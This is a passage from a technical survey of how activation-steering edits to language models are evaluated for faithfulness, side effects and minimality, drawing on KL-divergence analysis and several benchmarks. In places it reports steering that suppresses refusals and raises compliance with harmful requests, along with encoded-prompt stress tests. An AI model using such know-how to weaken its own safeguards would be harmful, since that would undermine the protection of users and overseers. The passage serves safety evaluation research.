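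In the opposite direction, the change within the answers is weighted by a, which comes from the original model, so no edit can alter it. The clean swap then has a divergence of 0.44 nats and the swap with leakage 0.47, which is the right order. But reversing the divergence doesn't solve the whole problem, because the edit that promotes "Yes" would have a divergence of only 0.32. That edit flips the answer less strongly, and the divergence in this direction barely increases when an unlikely token becomes more probable.

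### Measures that leave out the wanted change

A simple fix is to treat the two answers as a single item before computing the divergence, which removes the part within the answers and keeps the other two parts. The divergence would then be 0 for the clean swap, 0.314 for the edit that promotes "Yes" and 0.028 for the swap with leakage. These values match the verbal definition of faithfulness much better.

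Park and colleagues use a divergence of this kind, but in the opposite direction and over many pairs of words at once, treating each pair as one item. They also measure the total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant, and changes in the ranking of the items, giving more weight to items that were probable to begin with. They included the ranking because it can change considerably even when the divergence is low.

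Wang, Zhao and colleagues go further and leave out the answer tokens. They rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one before comparing them. This gives the part within the rest, without its weight. The measure doesn't detect leakage if the other tokens keep their proportions, so the third edit in the table would score a perfect 0.

They defend this choice by saying that the words they want to change have only a small share of the probability in their test contexts. This seems inconsistent with how they selected the contexts. They accepted a context only if its three most probable next tokens all belonged to the word pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. The part they report would therefore have a weight of at most 0.3 in the full divergence, and the parts they leave out could be larger. Their measure is still useful for detecting changes in the relative probabilities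 of the other tokens, but it should appear next to the change in the answers' combined probability.

An edit that changes only the logits of "Berlin" and "Paris" can still change the probabilities of "The" and "Yes", because all four probabilities must add up to one. The probabilities of "The" and "Yes" will rise or fall by the same factor. The part within the rest is zero exactly when the logits of all the other tokens shift by the same amount, so it tests whether an edit has affected only the answer tokens' logits. For the other tokens' probabilities to stay fixed, the between-groups part must be zero as well.

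### From one token to a whole response

F covers a single next token, but most applications involve longer text. An edit to the first word changes the text that the model reads before choosing the second, so its effects can build up. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, extend the divergence to whole responses. The chain rule applies again:

KL(edited responses ‖ original responses) = sum over positions of the average KL at that position

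The average at each position is over the beginnings of responses that the edited model would generate. The direction is the same as in F.

Sequence-level KL can be small even when the response changes completely. Suppose an edit makes the model begin with "Paris" and then continue exactly as the original model would have after "Paris". Every later position adds zero to the KL, although the rest of the response may now describe the wrong city. This is because the KL measures departures from the original model's choices given the text so far, not differences in content. Small departures also add up over a long response, so a divergence of 0.1 nats per token comes to about 51 nats over 512 tokens.

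Entesari and colleagues want to raise a reward, such as a rating of the response's quality, while keeping this divergence low. They add a separate steering vector u at each position of the response, to the last activation before the unembedding. Using gradient ascent to maximize the reward minus the sequence-level KL would require estimating how changing the vector at one position affects what the model writes afterwards. Estimating this from a limited number of sampled responses is noisy, so they replace the divergence with an approximation.

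### Half the variance of the logit changes

For a single position and a small steering vector, the approximation is

KL(edited ‖ original) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

Here F is a matrix called the Fisher information, and has nothing to do with the faithfulness score. The idea is that the divergence is zero when u is zero and cannot be negative, so its graph near that point looks like the bottom of a bowl. The matrix describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. With W for the unembedding matrix and p for the original model's probabilities, written as a vector, it is

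F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Adding u to the activation changes each token's logit, and uᵀFu is the variance of these changes under the original token probabilities. The approximate KL is half that variance. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities do not change. A large change to the logit of a token with a very low original probability also adds little to the variance.

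This is why vectors of equal length can change the output probabilities by very different amounts. In a toy example with the four tokens above, the activation has four entries, each the logit of one token. The table compares vectors of length 0.2 and 2.

| Effect of the vector | Length 0.2: ½ uᵀFu | Length 0.2: exact KL | Length 2: ½ uᵀFu | Length 2: exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all four logits equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
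| Raises only "Berlin" | 0.00480 | 0.00465 | 0.480 | 0.259 |
| Raises only "Yes" | 0.00095 | 0.00107 | 0.095 | 0.283 |

At length 0.2, the approximation is good, and raising "Berlin" moves the output probabilities over four times as much as raising "Yes". At length 2, the approximation gives nearly twice the true movement for "Berlin" and only a third of it for "Yes", so it wrongly ranks "Berlin" as the larger of the two.

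Entesari and colleagues' derivation explains the errors. The exact divergence depends on the variance along the whole path from the original logits to the edited ones, whereas the approximation uses only the variance at the start. The variance shrinks as "Berlin" rises from 0.60 to 0.92, so the approximation is too high. It grows as "Yes" rises from 0.05 to 0.28, so the approximation is too low. A low estimate is therefore least reassuring when a large edit promotes an unlikely token, which is when accuracy matters most for testing faithfulness.

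They prove that the error for one position is at most the cube of the length of the vector of logit changes. For the edits of length 2 in the example, the bound is 8 nats, which is too large to be useful.

### Steering with a Fisher penalty

Their method, MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization), starts with all steering vectors at zero. For each prompt, the model writes a batch of 16 or 32 responses. The method then shifts the vectors towards responses with above-average rewards, subtracts a penalty based on the Fisher matrix, and repeats this 16 or 32 times. It outputs the response with the highest reward from any batch. The Fisher matrix for each position comes from the first batch, which the unedited model wrote, and stays fixed.

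Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. One task used 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, and another model scored the responses. The other task used 120 programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward, and included only the three smaller models. They compared MISVO with AISP, an earlier method that steers at the same point, and with best-of-N, which samples the same number of responses from the unedited model and keeps the best.

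MISVO had the highest average reward in five of the seven combinations of model and task. It tied with best-of-N in a sixth, programming with Llama-3-8B, where both passed 73.3% of the tests. Entesari and colleagues count this tie as a win and report six out of seven. In the seventh, the preference task with the same model, AISP scored higher than MISVO (11.07 versus 10.80). MISVO's gains over best-of-N were mostly modest. On programming, they were 3.6 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.2 for Gemma3-4B.

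A separate test on 100 prompts with the smallest model measured how far the steered probabilities had moved:

| Method | Average reward | Length of all vectors combined | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
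| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none | none |

The differences in KL are much clearer than those in reward, which varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt. Vector length is a poor guide to KL. AISP's vectors were more than five times as long as those of steering without a penalty, but their KL was less than twice as high. MISVO's vectors were 28% shorter than those of steering without a penalty. If KL grew with the square of length, it would have fallen from 162 to about 83 nats, but it fell to 47.5. The Fisher penalty therefore probably moved the vectors toward directions that raise KL less, as well as shortening them, although the quadratic rule is only a rough guide at these sizes.

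The penalty on length was by far the most faithful steering method by KL alone, keeping KL below 1 nat, but its reward was lower than without steering. A direct penalty on KL led to a higher KL than the approximation did. Noise in the gradient is a plausible reason, but Entesari and colleagues do not establish the cause. The table covers only one configuration of each method, and a different penalty weight might change the order.

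These KL values were measured at positions in responses that the original model wrote, so they are not quite the sequence-level KL defined above. If steering leads the model into unusual text and its predictions become strange only there, this measurement misses it. The divergence of 47.5 nats is also not small, since it averages 0.09 nats per token over the maximum response length of 512 tokens, and more if the responses were shorter. Entesari and colleagues also report that repetition within the responses and their similarity to the prompt stayed close to best-of-N, but acknowledge that neither result establishes closeness to the original model.

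They prove that, for small vectors, the penalty's gradient matches that of the true sequence-level KL up to an error that grows with the square of the vector's length. The proof does not guarantee a low KL after a large intervention. Recomputing the Fisher matrix from the steered model's own responses at each step should be more accurate, but it did not raise the reward. In a single run of each, the reward was 8.92 with full recomputation and 9.26 with the fixed matrix.

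### Earlier layers and larger edits

Most steering edits earlier layers, so the change passes through the rest of the model before it affects the logits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues extend the approximation to this case by replacing F with JᵀFJ. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the earlier activation changes the last one.

They found that an edit's effect on the output probabilities depends heavily on its direction. In the smallest GPT-2, the effect was tens of millions of times as large in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one with any measurable effect. Most of the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 18 of 768 directions at layer 3, and about 131 at layer 11. In two models with 8 billion parameters, most of it was in the equivalent of three to six of 4,096 directions, though they could only approximate the matrix for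 these models.

Their method looks for the direction that achieves a given change with the least estimated disturbance to the output probabilities. They tested it on three changes to English verbs, such as "run" to "runs", and compared it with five other steering methods at equal strength of the intended change. The other methods typically disturbed the probabilities of the remaining tokens 1.4 to 6.5 times as much in the smallest GPT-2, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in the early and middle layers of the larger models. When they assumed that all directions disturb the output equally and otherwise kept their procedure, the disturbance was typically 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 and 1.8 and 2.5 times as large in the larger models, so a good part of the gain comes from accounting for the differences between directions. In the deepest layers they tested in the larger models, this advantage was no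 longer significant.

All these comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the intended strength. One of the five, the prompt-pair method of Turner and colleagues, reached it for only 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2. The figures also use the measure that ignores leakage from the answers, so they cannot show whether the method also reduces that leakage.

The approximation may be more useful for choosing a direction than for predicting how far the output probabilities move. In small artificial models, where Wang, Zhao and colleagues could compute the best direction exactly, they used edits typically 82 to 1,183 times larger than the largest size for which their theory guarantees an accurate prediction. The direction they chose still almost matched the best one. On the real models, they divided a large edit into up to 30 small steps and updated the Fisher matrix along the way.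 They then computed the final divergence from the edited model's actual output probabilities.

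## Faithfulness elsewhere: side effects on other tasks and behaviours

An edit with a low KL divergence on questions about capital cities may still change the model's output much more on other prompts, because its effect depends on how probable each token already was. Suppose an edit raises the logit of "Sure" by 3 and leaves all other logits alone. After a question about Germany's capital, "Sure" might have a probability of 0.0001, and the edited distribution then diverges from the original by about 0.004 nats. After a harmful request, the unedited model might begin with "Sure" 20% of the time and otherwise refuse. The edit raises this probability to 83%, and the divergence is 0.93 nats.

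In a real model, the logit changes also differ from prompt to prompt, because later layers combine the edited activation with different text. This matters a great deal for steering vectors that researchers add at every position of every prompt. It matters less for Stoehr and colleagues' fixed scalars and vectors, which are tied to token positions and so have little use on other text. Coherence ratings like those of Bhalla and colleagues don't rule out side effects, since a model can write coherent instructions for something it should have refused to explain.

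### What an evaluator has to choose

Nobody can test every behaviour on every prompt, so any measurement of side effects depends on what the evaluator decides to check. Evaluators often use benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning because these have right answers and are easy to score, but they are poor at detecting whether a model has become more flattering or easier to persuade to do something dangerous.

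The choice of prompts matters as much as the list of behaviours, because a change in behaviour is visible only on prompts that can elicit that behaviour. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may look normal on cooking questions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses six sets of prompts. "Book me a flight" tests whether the model asks for the missing details or guesses them. An angry customer's complaint tests whether it shows empathy, and a borderline request tests whether it refuses too much or too little.

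The evaluator also has to choose the steering strength. Stronger steering usually causes more side effects, so a method can look harmless only because it was tested at a low strength. Some of the studies below use the strength that best produces the intended effect, some use the best strength that passes a check for damage, and some use a range of strengths. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable.

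Finally, some differences are noise. A model that samples its words at random gets slightly different scores on every run, and a study with thousands of comparisons will include some large differences by chance. Repeated samples and confidence intervals help separate this noise from real side effects.

### Side effects across safety benchmarks

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour shifts others. Their benchmark, titled SteeringControl in its 2025 version, now covers 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. After each intervention, they also scored the model on all the other areas.

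Their two measures are

Effectiveness = average over target datasets of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (steered score − original score)²)

Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If three other scores change by +6, −8 and 0 points, the entanglement is 5.8 points. Siu and colleagues do not rescale entanglement by the original score, because that could make a trivial change in a nearly perfect score look very large.

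Squaring the changes makes an improvement count as much as a loss. This fits the definition of faithfulness, but a user might welcome some of the changes. Squaring also prevents random changes from cancelling out. If an edit flips 10% of the answers on a 400-question test, with gains and losses equally likely, accuracy typically moves by about 1.6 points even though the model is no better or worse. Small entanglement values are therefore hard to tell from zero without the significance tests that Siu and colleagues report for individual datasets.

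The benchmark also directly tests whether KL is an adequate safeguard. The standard setting excluded any combination of layer and strength with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, but side effects remained. Entanglement was highest for social behaviours and for normative judgment, which covers moral questions and political views. It exceeded 10% in both areas in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2% in all three models, so an evaluator who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the change.

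The KL filter was still useful. Without it, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Requiring low divergence on ordinary prompts screens out some of the worst settings, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are harmless.

Some side effects would have been hard to guess. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Suppressing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B do much worse on explicit bias but barely changed that score in Qwen-2.5-7B. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one disturbs others, but their experiments do not test this.

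### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Siu and colleagues steered only a handful of behaviours. Ong and colleagues tried to steer each of 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to adding security checks to code, and measured the effect on all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built each steering direction with contrastive activation addition, using about 50 pairs of prompts that expressed or suppressed the behaviour. They discarded directions that did not reliably change the target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 directions in the three models respectively, but still measured side effects on all 67 behaviours.

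To keep the text intact, they limited each direction to the widest range of strengths that raised the text's perplexity by at most 20% and did not make it too repetitive. Perplexity here measures how unexpected the steered text is to the unsteered model. They then generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at five evenly spaced strengths within this range, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

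For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average slope over the prompts is one entry of the cross-effect matrix, with the steered behaviour as the row and the measured behaviour as the column. Multiplying the slope by the width of the strength range gives the change in score. For example, if the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 10 points per unit of strength, the score changes by 0.4 over the whole range. This is the difference between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering, so the change from the unsteered model is about half as large.

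The matrix for Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 entries to test for side effects. If steering had no side effects, testing each entry at the usual 5% level would still produce about 170 false alarms. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects to 5%. They also rebuilt the matrices from two separate halves of the prompts, and the rank correlations between the halves were 0.73 to 0.86. In a small control experiment, steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

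Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of the model's policies raised initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points.

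A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It ranges from elaborate answers, with many examples and suggestions, to terse ones. Response length accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it does not explain the pattern alone. About half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged after this pattern is removed.

Side effects between two behaviours are not always symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the behaviour pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs.

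The straight-line fit can miss a behaviour that increases whichever way the researcher steers, as hallucination did in Raj's free-text tests. The slope may then be close to zero, and the matrix will show no effect. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and found only a little, but they tested only the entries that were already significant, where such cases are least likely to appear.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second model from a different family had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the judge on the scores it checked, but human agreement was weaker. One of the researchers rated 15 of the most important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, working from ratings that a language model had drafted. The rank correlation with the judge reached the target of 0.70 on only four behaviours. The large effects on empathy or the use of analogies are therefore better supported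 than those on behaviours where the judge and the researcher disagreed.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring the full matrix takes a lot of computation, so Ong and colleagues also tried to predict its entries from text that the unsteered model had written. A common shortcut is to compare two steering directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This value is the same whichever direction is taken first, so it can't predict that steering for thoroughness raises the disclosure of uncertainty while steering for disclosure lowers thoroughness. The best version of this approach explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction was also a poor safety check, because it did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

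Their own method has two parts. A probe r for each behaviour estimates the judge's score from an activation in a later layer. A matrix W estimates how activations at the steered layer carry over to that later layer. For a steering direction v, the predicted side effect is

(Wv) · r

Wv estimates the added vector as it will appear at the later layer, and its dot product with r measures how far it moves the activation towards a higher score for the measured behaviour. Because v depends on the steered behaviour and r on the measured one, the predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering B on A.

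The results are useful but modest. For a new steering direction, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect method to between 0.83 and 0.91. Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

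Cosine similarity did nearly as well on this last test, at 66% to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three models. The new method has clearer advantages in ranking side effects and in covering behaviours that have no working steering direction. However, the top 10% of its ranking contained only about a fifth of the largest effects. It can help an evaluator decide what to test first, but behaviours it ranks low still need testing.

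### Pass-or-fail gates

A large table of side effects doesn't tell a user whether an intervention is good enough to use. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, turn the measurements into verdicts. For each method, they choose the strength that gives the best control on a separate calibration set, and then keep it fixed for every test. The intervention has to pass three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
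|---|---|
| Control | The target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, which is at least 0.15 above the unsteered model. Accuracy on the target rises by at least 0.05, and the variance across prompts is at most 0.020. |
| Utility | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 0.02. |
| Robustness | Under every stress test, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its normal average probability. |

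The utility gate tests for side effects on other tasks, using four benchmarks of reading, knowledge and language understanding. The methods' results differed sharply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point on any benchmark. A method that steers along the main direction of variation in the contrasting activations lowered accuracy by 20 points on one reading benchmark and raised it by nearly 4 points on another benchmark, so an overall average would have understated the damage.

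The stress tests change the prompt while keeping the question the same. Some give the model a role to play or change the answer labels, and one encodes the question in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On the refusal task, Ding and colleagues report verdicts for two methods in four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. Contrastive activation addition passed the utility gate in all four models, while steering along a direction from a trained probe failed it in all four.

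Only one combination passed the robustness gate, and its pass is misleading. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for contrastive activation addition:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
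| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

With Base64, all four models ended up close to 0.5, the probability expected from guessing between two answers. Gemma-7B passed because its steered probability started low and so dropped less. Any intervention whose normal probability is 0.62 or less could drop to guessing and still pass. The ratio also doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one on the same encoded questions, so a low value may mean only that the model can't read Base64.

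The control gate, by contrast, can fail an intervention that has a large effect. The probe-based method raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on the refusal task from 0.32 to 0.74, but the average probability of the target answer reached only 0.64, below the required 0.70. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting results on separate development data, and other reasonable thresholds could change some verdicts. They publish the underlying numbers alongside the verdicts, so readers can apply their own thresholds.

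### Tolerance rules

Ding and colleagues choose the strength for its effect on the target, then check for damage. A tolerance rule excludes strengths that do too much damage before one is chosen. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *PRISM*, a study of tool calls, which are requests from a model to run an external function such as a database search. They allowed a strength only if accuracy on legitimate tasks that required a tool fell by at most five percentage points and the responses met certain quality limits. From the allowed strengths, they chose the smallest whose benefit was within one standard error of the best. If no strength helped, they set the strength to zero.

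On the final test of 914 legitimate tasks, accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points across all the interventions, well within the limit. The rule restricted Ministral-3-8B to low steering strengths, so the intended effects on that model were small. Bonás and colleagues steered the models on prompts in several languages but checked legitimate tool use only in English, so the rule does not directly protect people who use the models in Hindi or Arabic.

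Raj used stricter rules, limiting drops in accuracy to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Each of three benchmarks, covering knowledge, science questions and common sense, had to stay within the limit, so a gain on one could not make up for a loss on another. The limit applied to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval rather than to the measured change. If accuracy fell by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.8, the setting would fail the 1-point limit and pass the 3-point limit. This keeps an intervention from passing just because the test was too small and noisy to detect the damage.

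With the 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction had no useful nonzero setting. Of the other 24, only 9 stayed within the limit on new questions and still produced the intended effect. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did so, and with the 5-point limit, 43 of 56. Raj acknowledges that many of the failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than a real loss. A user who wants a tight guarantee should still confirm it on questions not used to choose the strength.

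### Training a layer to limit side effects

Tolerance rules only choose among existing interventions, but other researchers try to build interventions that do less damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) estimates which directions in the activations cause damage when disturbed and avoids them when steering. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead change the part of the model that receives the edit.

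Supervised Transcoder Replacement replaces one MLP block with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoders had 65,536 features in two Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama-3.1-8B, and steering could change only 256 of them. Separate features are meant to make it easier to change one behaviour without disturbing another.

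Yu and colleagues train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- With steering on, the first term rewards the target behaviour, which here is corrigibility.
- With steering still on, the second penalises the KL divergence between the original model and the modified one on harmful requests. This protects the original model's refusals.
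- With steering off, the third penalises the same divergence on the target examples, the harmful requests and general text.

After training, they discard the temporary vector and fit an ordinary steering method to the modified model. That method needs no safeguard of its own. The table shows results for one such method, which learns a vector solely to increase corrigibility. Compliance is the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled on three datasets not used in training. Corrigibility is the average probability of the corrigible answer, as a percentage.

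| Version of the model | Gemma-3-4B: compliance | Gemma-3-4B: corrigibility | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Llama-3.1-8B: corrigibility | Gemma-3-12B: compliance | Gemma-3-12B: corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 11.4 | 77.1 | 17.2 | 76.7 | 10.9 | 73.2 |
| Original, steered | 42.5 | 79.7 | 20.4 | 74.1 | 35.0 | 82.0 |
| With transcoder, unsteered | 10.9 | 78.5 | 16.3 | 79.3 | 11.1 | 78.2 |
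| With transcoder, steered | 14.4 | 79.6 | 15.4 | 84.7 | 12.9 | 84.1 |

Ordinary steering nearly quadrupled Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful requests while raising corrigibility by less than three points. An evaluation limited to questions about corrigibility would have missed the extra compliance. With the transcoder, corrigibility rose about as much, but most of the extra compliance disappeared. The transcoder also reduced the harmful compliance caused by contrastive activation addition in all three models. The benefit was smaller for OPIUM, which already includes a safeguard, and was indistinguishable from zero for OPIUM in Llama-3.1-8B.

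However, the transcoder itself changes the model. In Gemma-3-12B, it raised corrigibility by five points before any steering, almost half of the total gain, so switching the steering off no longer restores the original model. The tests also focus on the behaviour that training protected. They give good evidence that the protection extends to new harmful requests, but not that it extends to mathematics, political views or other behaviours that steering can disturb.

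### What a finite set of checks can establish

The general objection is that no list of tests can establish that an intervention has preserved a model's behaviour, because there is always another behaviour or prompt to test. Raj's results show that this problem arises in practice. The interventions chosen under the 3-point limit had passed checks on three benchmarks, yet accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the limit did not cover, fell by 10.2 points on average. The models' perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by an average of 6.6%. Tests can also miss a problem if they use only ordinary prompts. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering left refusals of ordinary harmful requests intact but made the model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which people write to get round its safeguards.

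The objection rules out any claim that an intervention has no side effects, but not a narrower claim, such as that accuracy on a named benchmark falls by no more than three points at a given strength. Raj recommends reading results this literally. A finite sample can even support a precise statement about a well-defined population of prompts. If 300 prompts drawn at random from a company's customer enquiries produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such enquiries would produce one. This doesn't cover customers who are trying to cause a failure, and it stops being reliable if the enquiries change.

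Evaluators cannot sample behaviours at random in a comparable way, because nobody has a complete list of them. They can still set some tests aside until they have finalised the intervention, as Raj did with GSM8K. Success on those tests is better evidence that the intervention preserves other behaviours in general than success on the tests that guided the choice, and failure is a useful warning of side effects.

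One pattern accounts for much of the variation in side effects in Ong and colleagues' matrices, so an evaluator should be able to detect a large share of it with a few tests of how elaborate the answers are, rather than checking every behaviour separately. Safety is the most important exception. In the two Gemma models, that pattern explained less than half of the side effects on the main safety behaviours, so these need tests of their own.

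A test that finds no significant change is also weak evidence that behaviour was preserved if the test could not have detected a change. Raj's GSM8K test used 64 questions, so each question was worth 1.6 percentage points. The confidence interval included zero in 42 of the 56 combinations, but many of those intervals must have been wide enough to also include a serious loss. To claim that behaviour is preserved, an evaluator should state the largest acceptable change and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

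Another way to limit side effects is conditional steering, which intervenes only when the prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen kind of prompt. The model is unchanged on all other prompts, so its behaviour there doesn't need testing, but evaluators still need to test whether the intervention switches on for the right prompts. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually reduced side effects compared with steering without a KL filter, but on bias the intervention switched on too often. Conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to comply with harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments.

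## Minimality: how few parameters, locations or units are changed

Changing fewer of a model's internal numbers makes an edit easier to study, and researchers hope it also helps avoid side effects. Stoehr and colleagues measure minimality by the number of parameters an intervention uses. This number is easy to compute, but it depends partly on choices that have little to do with how much the edit changes the model.

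### The count and the penalty

Let θ be the list of all the parameters of an intervention. For activation scaling, these are the scalars α, and for steering vectors they are the entries of every vector v. There are two common ways to turn θ into a single number:

L0 = the number of entries of θ that are not zero

L1 = the sum of the absolute values of the entries of θ

For θ = (2, 0, −0.5, 0), L0 is 2 and L1 is 2.5. Stoehr and colleagues negate the norm, so an intervention that does nothing gets the best possible score, zero, on minimality as well as faithfulness.

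The goal is to minimize the number of nonzero parameters, but gradient descent can't reduce this count directly. Moving a parameter from 0.50 to 0.49 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Training therefore penalizes the L1 norm, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which falls with every step towards zero. A penalty on the squares of the parameters would also fall, but its gradient shrinks as a parameter approaches zero, while the L1 gradient stays the same size until the parameter reaches zero.

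In a made-up example, a parameter would settle at a without a penalty, and setting it to θ instead adds ½(θ − a)² to the loss. The table shows where the parameter settles under three penalties, each with a weight of 0.3.

| Value without a penalty | Penalty on the count (L0) | Penalty on the absolute value (L1) | Penalty on half the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

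L1 removes the small parameter, as a penalty on the count would, whereas the penalty on squares only shrinks it. But L1 also shrinks the large parameter, which a penalty on the count would leave unchanged. Statisticians have long used L1 to select variables, in a method called the LASSO.

For evaluation, Stoehr and colleagues go back to counting parameters, but they ignore any with an absolute value below 0.01. Some tolerance is sensible because gradient descent moves in finite steps and tends to jump back and forth across zero without landing on it. The count still depends on the training setup. The parameters start as random noise, and Stoehr and colleagues report that more noise, longer training or a weaker L1 penalty leaves them further from zero. With no penalty, a parameter that had no effect on the output would keep its random starting value, and it would be counted if the absolute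 value was 0.01 or more.

### Parameter totals in GPT2-XL

Even before training, the three kinds of intervention differ greatly in how many parameters they have. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and activation vectors with 1,600 entries. For a prompt of 19 tokens and one site per layer, the totals are:

- activation scalars: 48 × 19 = 912
- dynamic scalars: 48 × 1,600 = 76,800
- steering vectors: 48 × 19 × 1,600 = 1,459,200

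Stoehr and colleagues give the first and last of these figures, and the middle one follows from the single learned vector per layer and site. Doubling the prompt to 38 tokens would leave the dynamic scalars at 76,800 and double the other two totals. The fixed scalars would reach 76,800 only with a 1,600-token prompt, which is longer than GPT2-XL can process at once.

These totals include every parameter available to training, while the 0.01 rule counts only those that training uses. A strong enough penalty could in principle reduce a set of steering vectors to a few hundred entries, fewer than the 912 scalars. The totals still matter for the risk of overfitting.

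### Ways to change the count without changing the edit

The threshold is relative for scalars and absolute for vectors. A scalar of 0.01 changes an activation by 1% of its length, while a vector entry of 0.01 is a fixed amount that may be large or negligible depending on the layer and the model.

On an activation of length 10, a scalar of 0.01 counts as one parameter and adds a vector of length 0.1. A steering vector whose 1,600 entries are all either 0.009 or −0.009 counts as zero parameters, but its length is 0.009 × √1,600 = 0.36, so it moves the activation more than three times as far. Adding this vector to the residual stream after each of the 48 layers would contribute a total length of 17.3, and the count would still be zero. On an activation of length 1,000, the scalar would add a vector of length 10, which is longer than the single steering vector.

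Stoehr and colleagues' steering vectors may not have looked like that, since L1 training discourages large numbers of small entries unless they all help. But the count alone doesn't show whether they did. Dividing each vector's entries by the typical size of an activation entry at that point in the model would make the comparison between vectors and scalars fairer. Counting at several thresholds would also show whether the comparison depends on the choice of 0.01.

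The L1 penalty has a related weakness. Both kinds of edit multiply the parameters by the intervention strength β, so doubling β and halving every parameter halves L1 without changing the edited model. The thresholded count can drop too, because a parameter of 0.015 becomes 0.0075 and no longer counts. Stoehr and colleagues avoid this problem by always using β = 1 and β = −1, but L1 values from papers with different conventions are not comparable. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because the model could shrink its features and enlarge the vectors they stand for. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) prevents this by fixing the length of those vectors at one.

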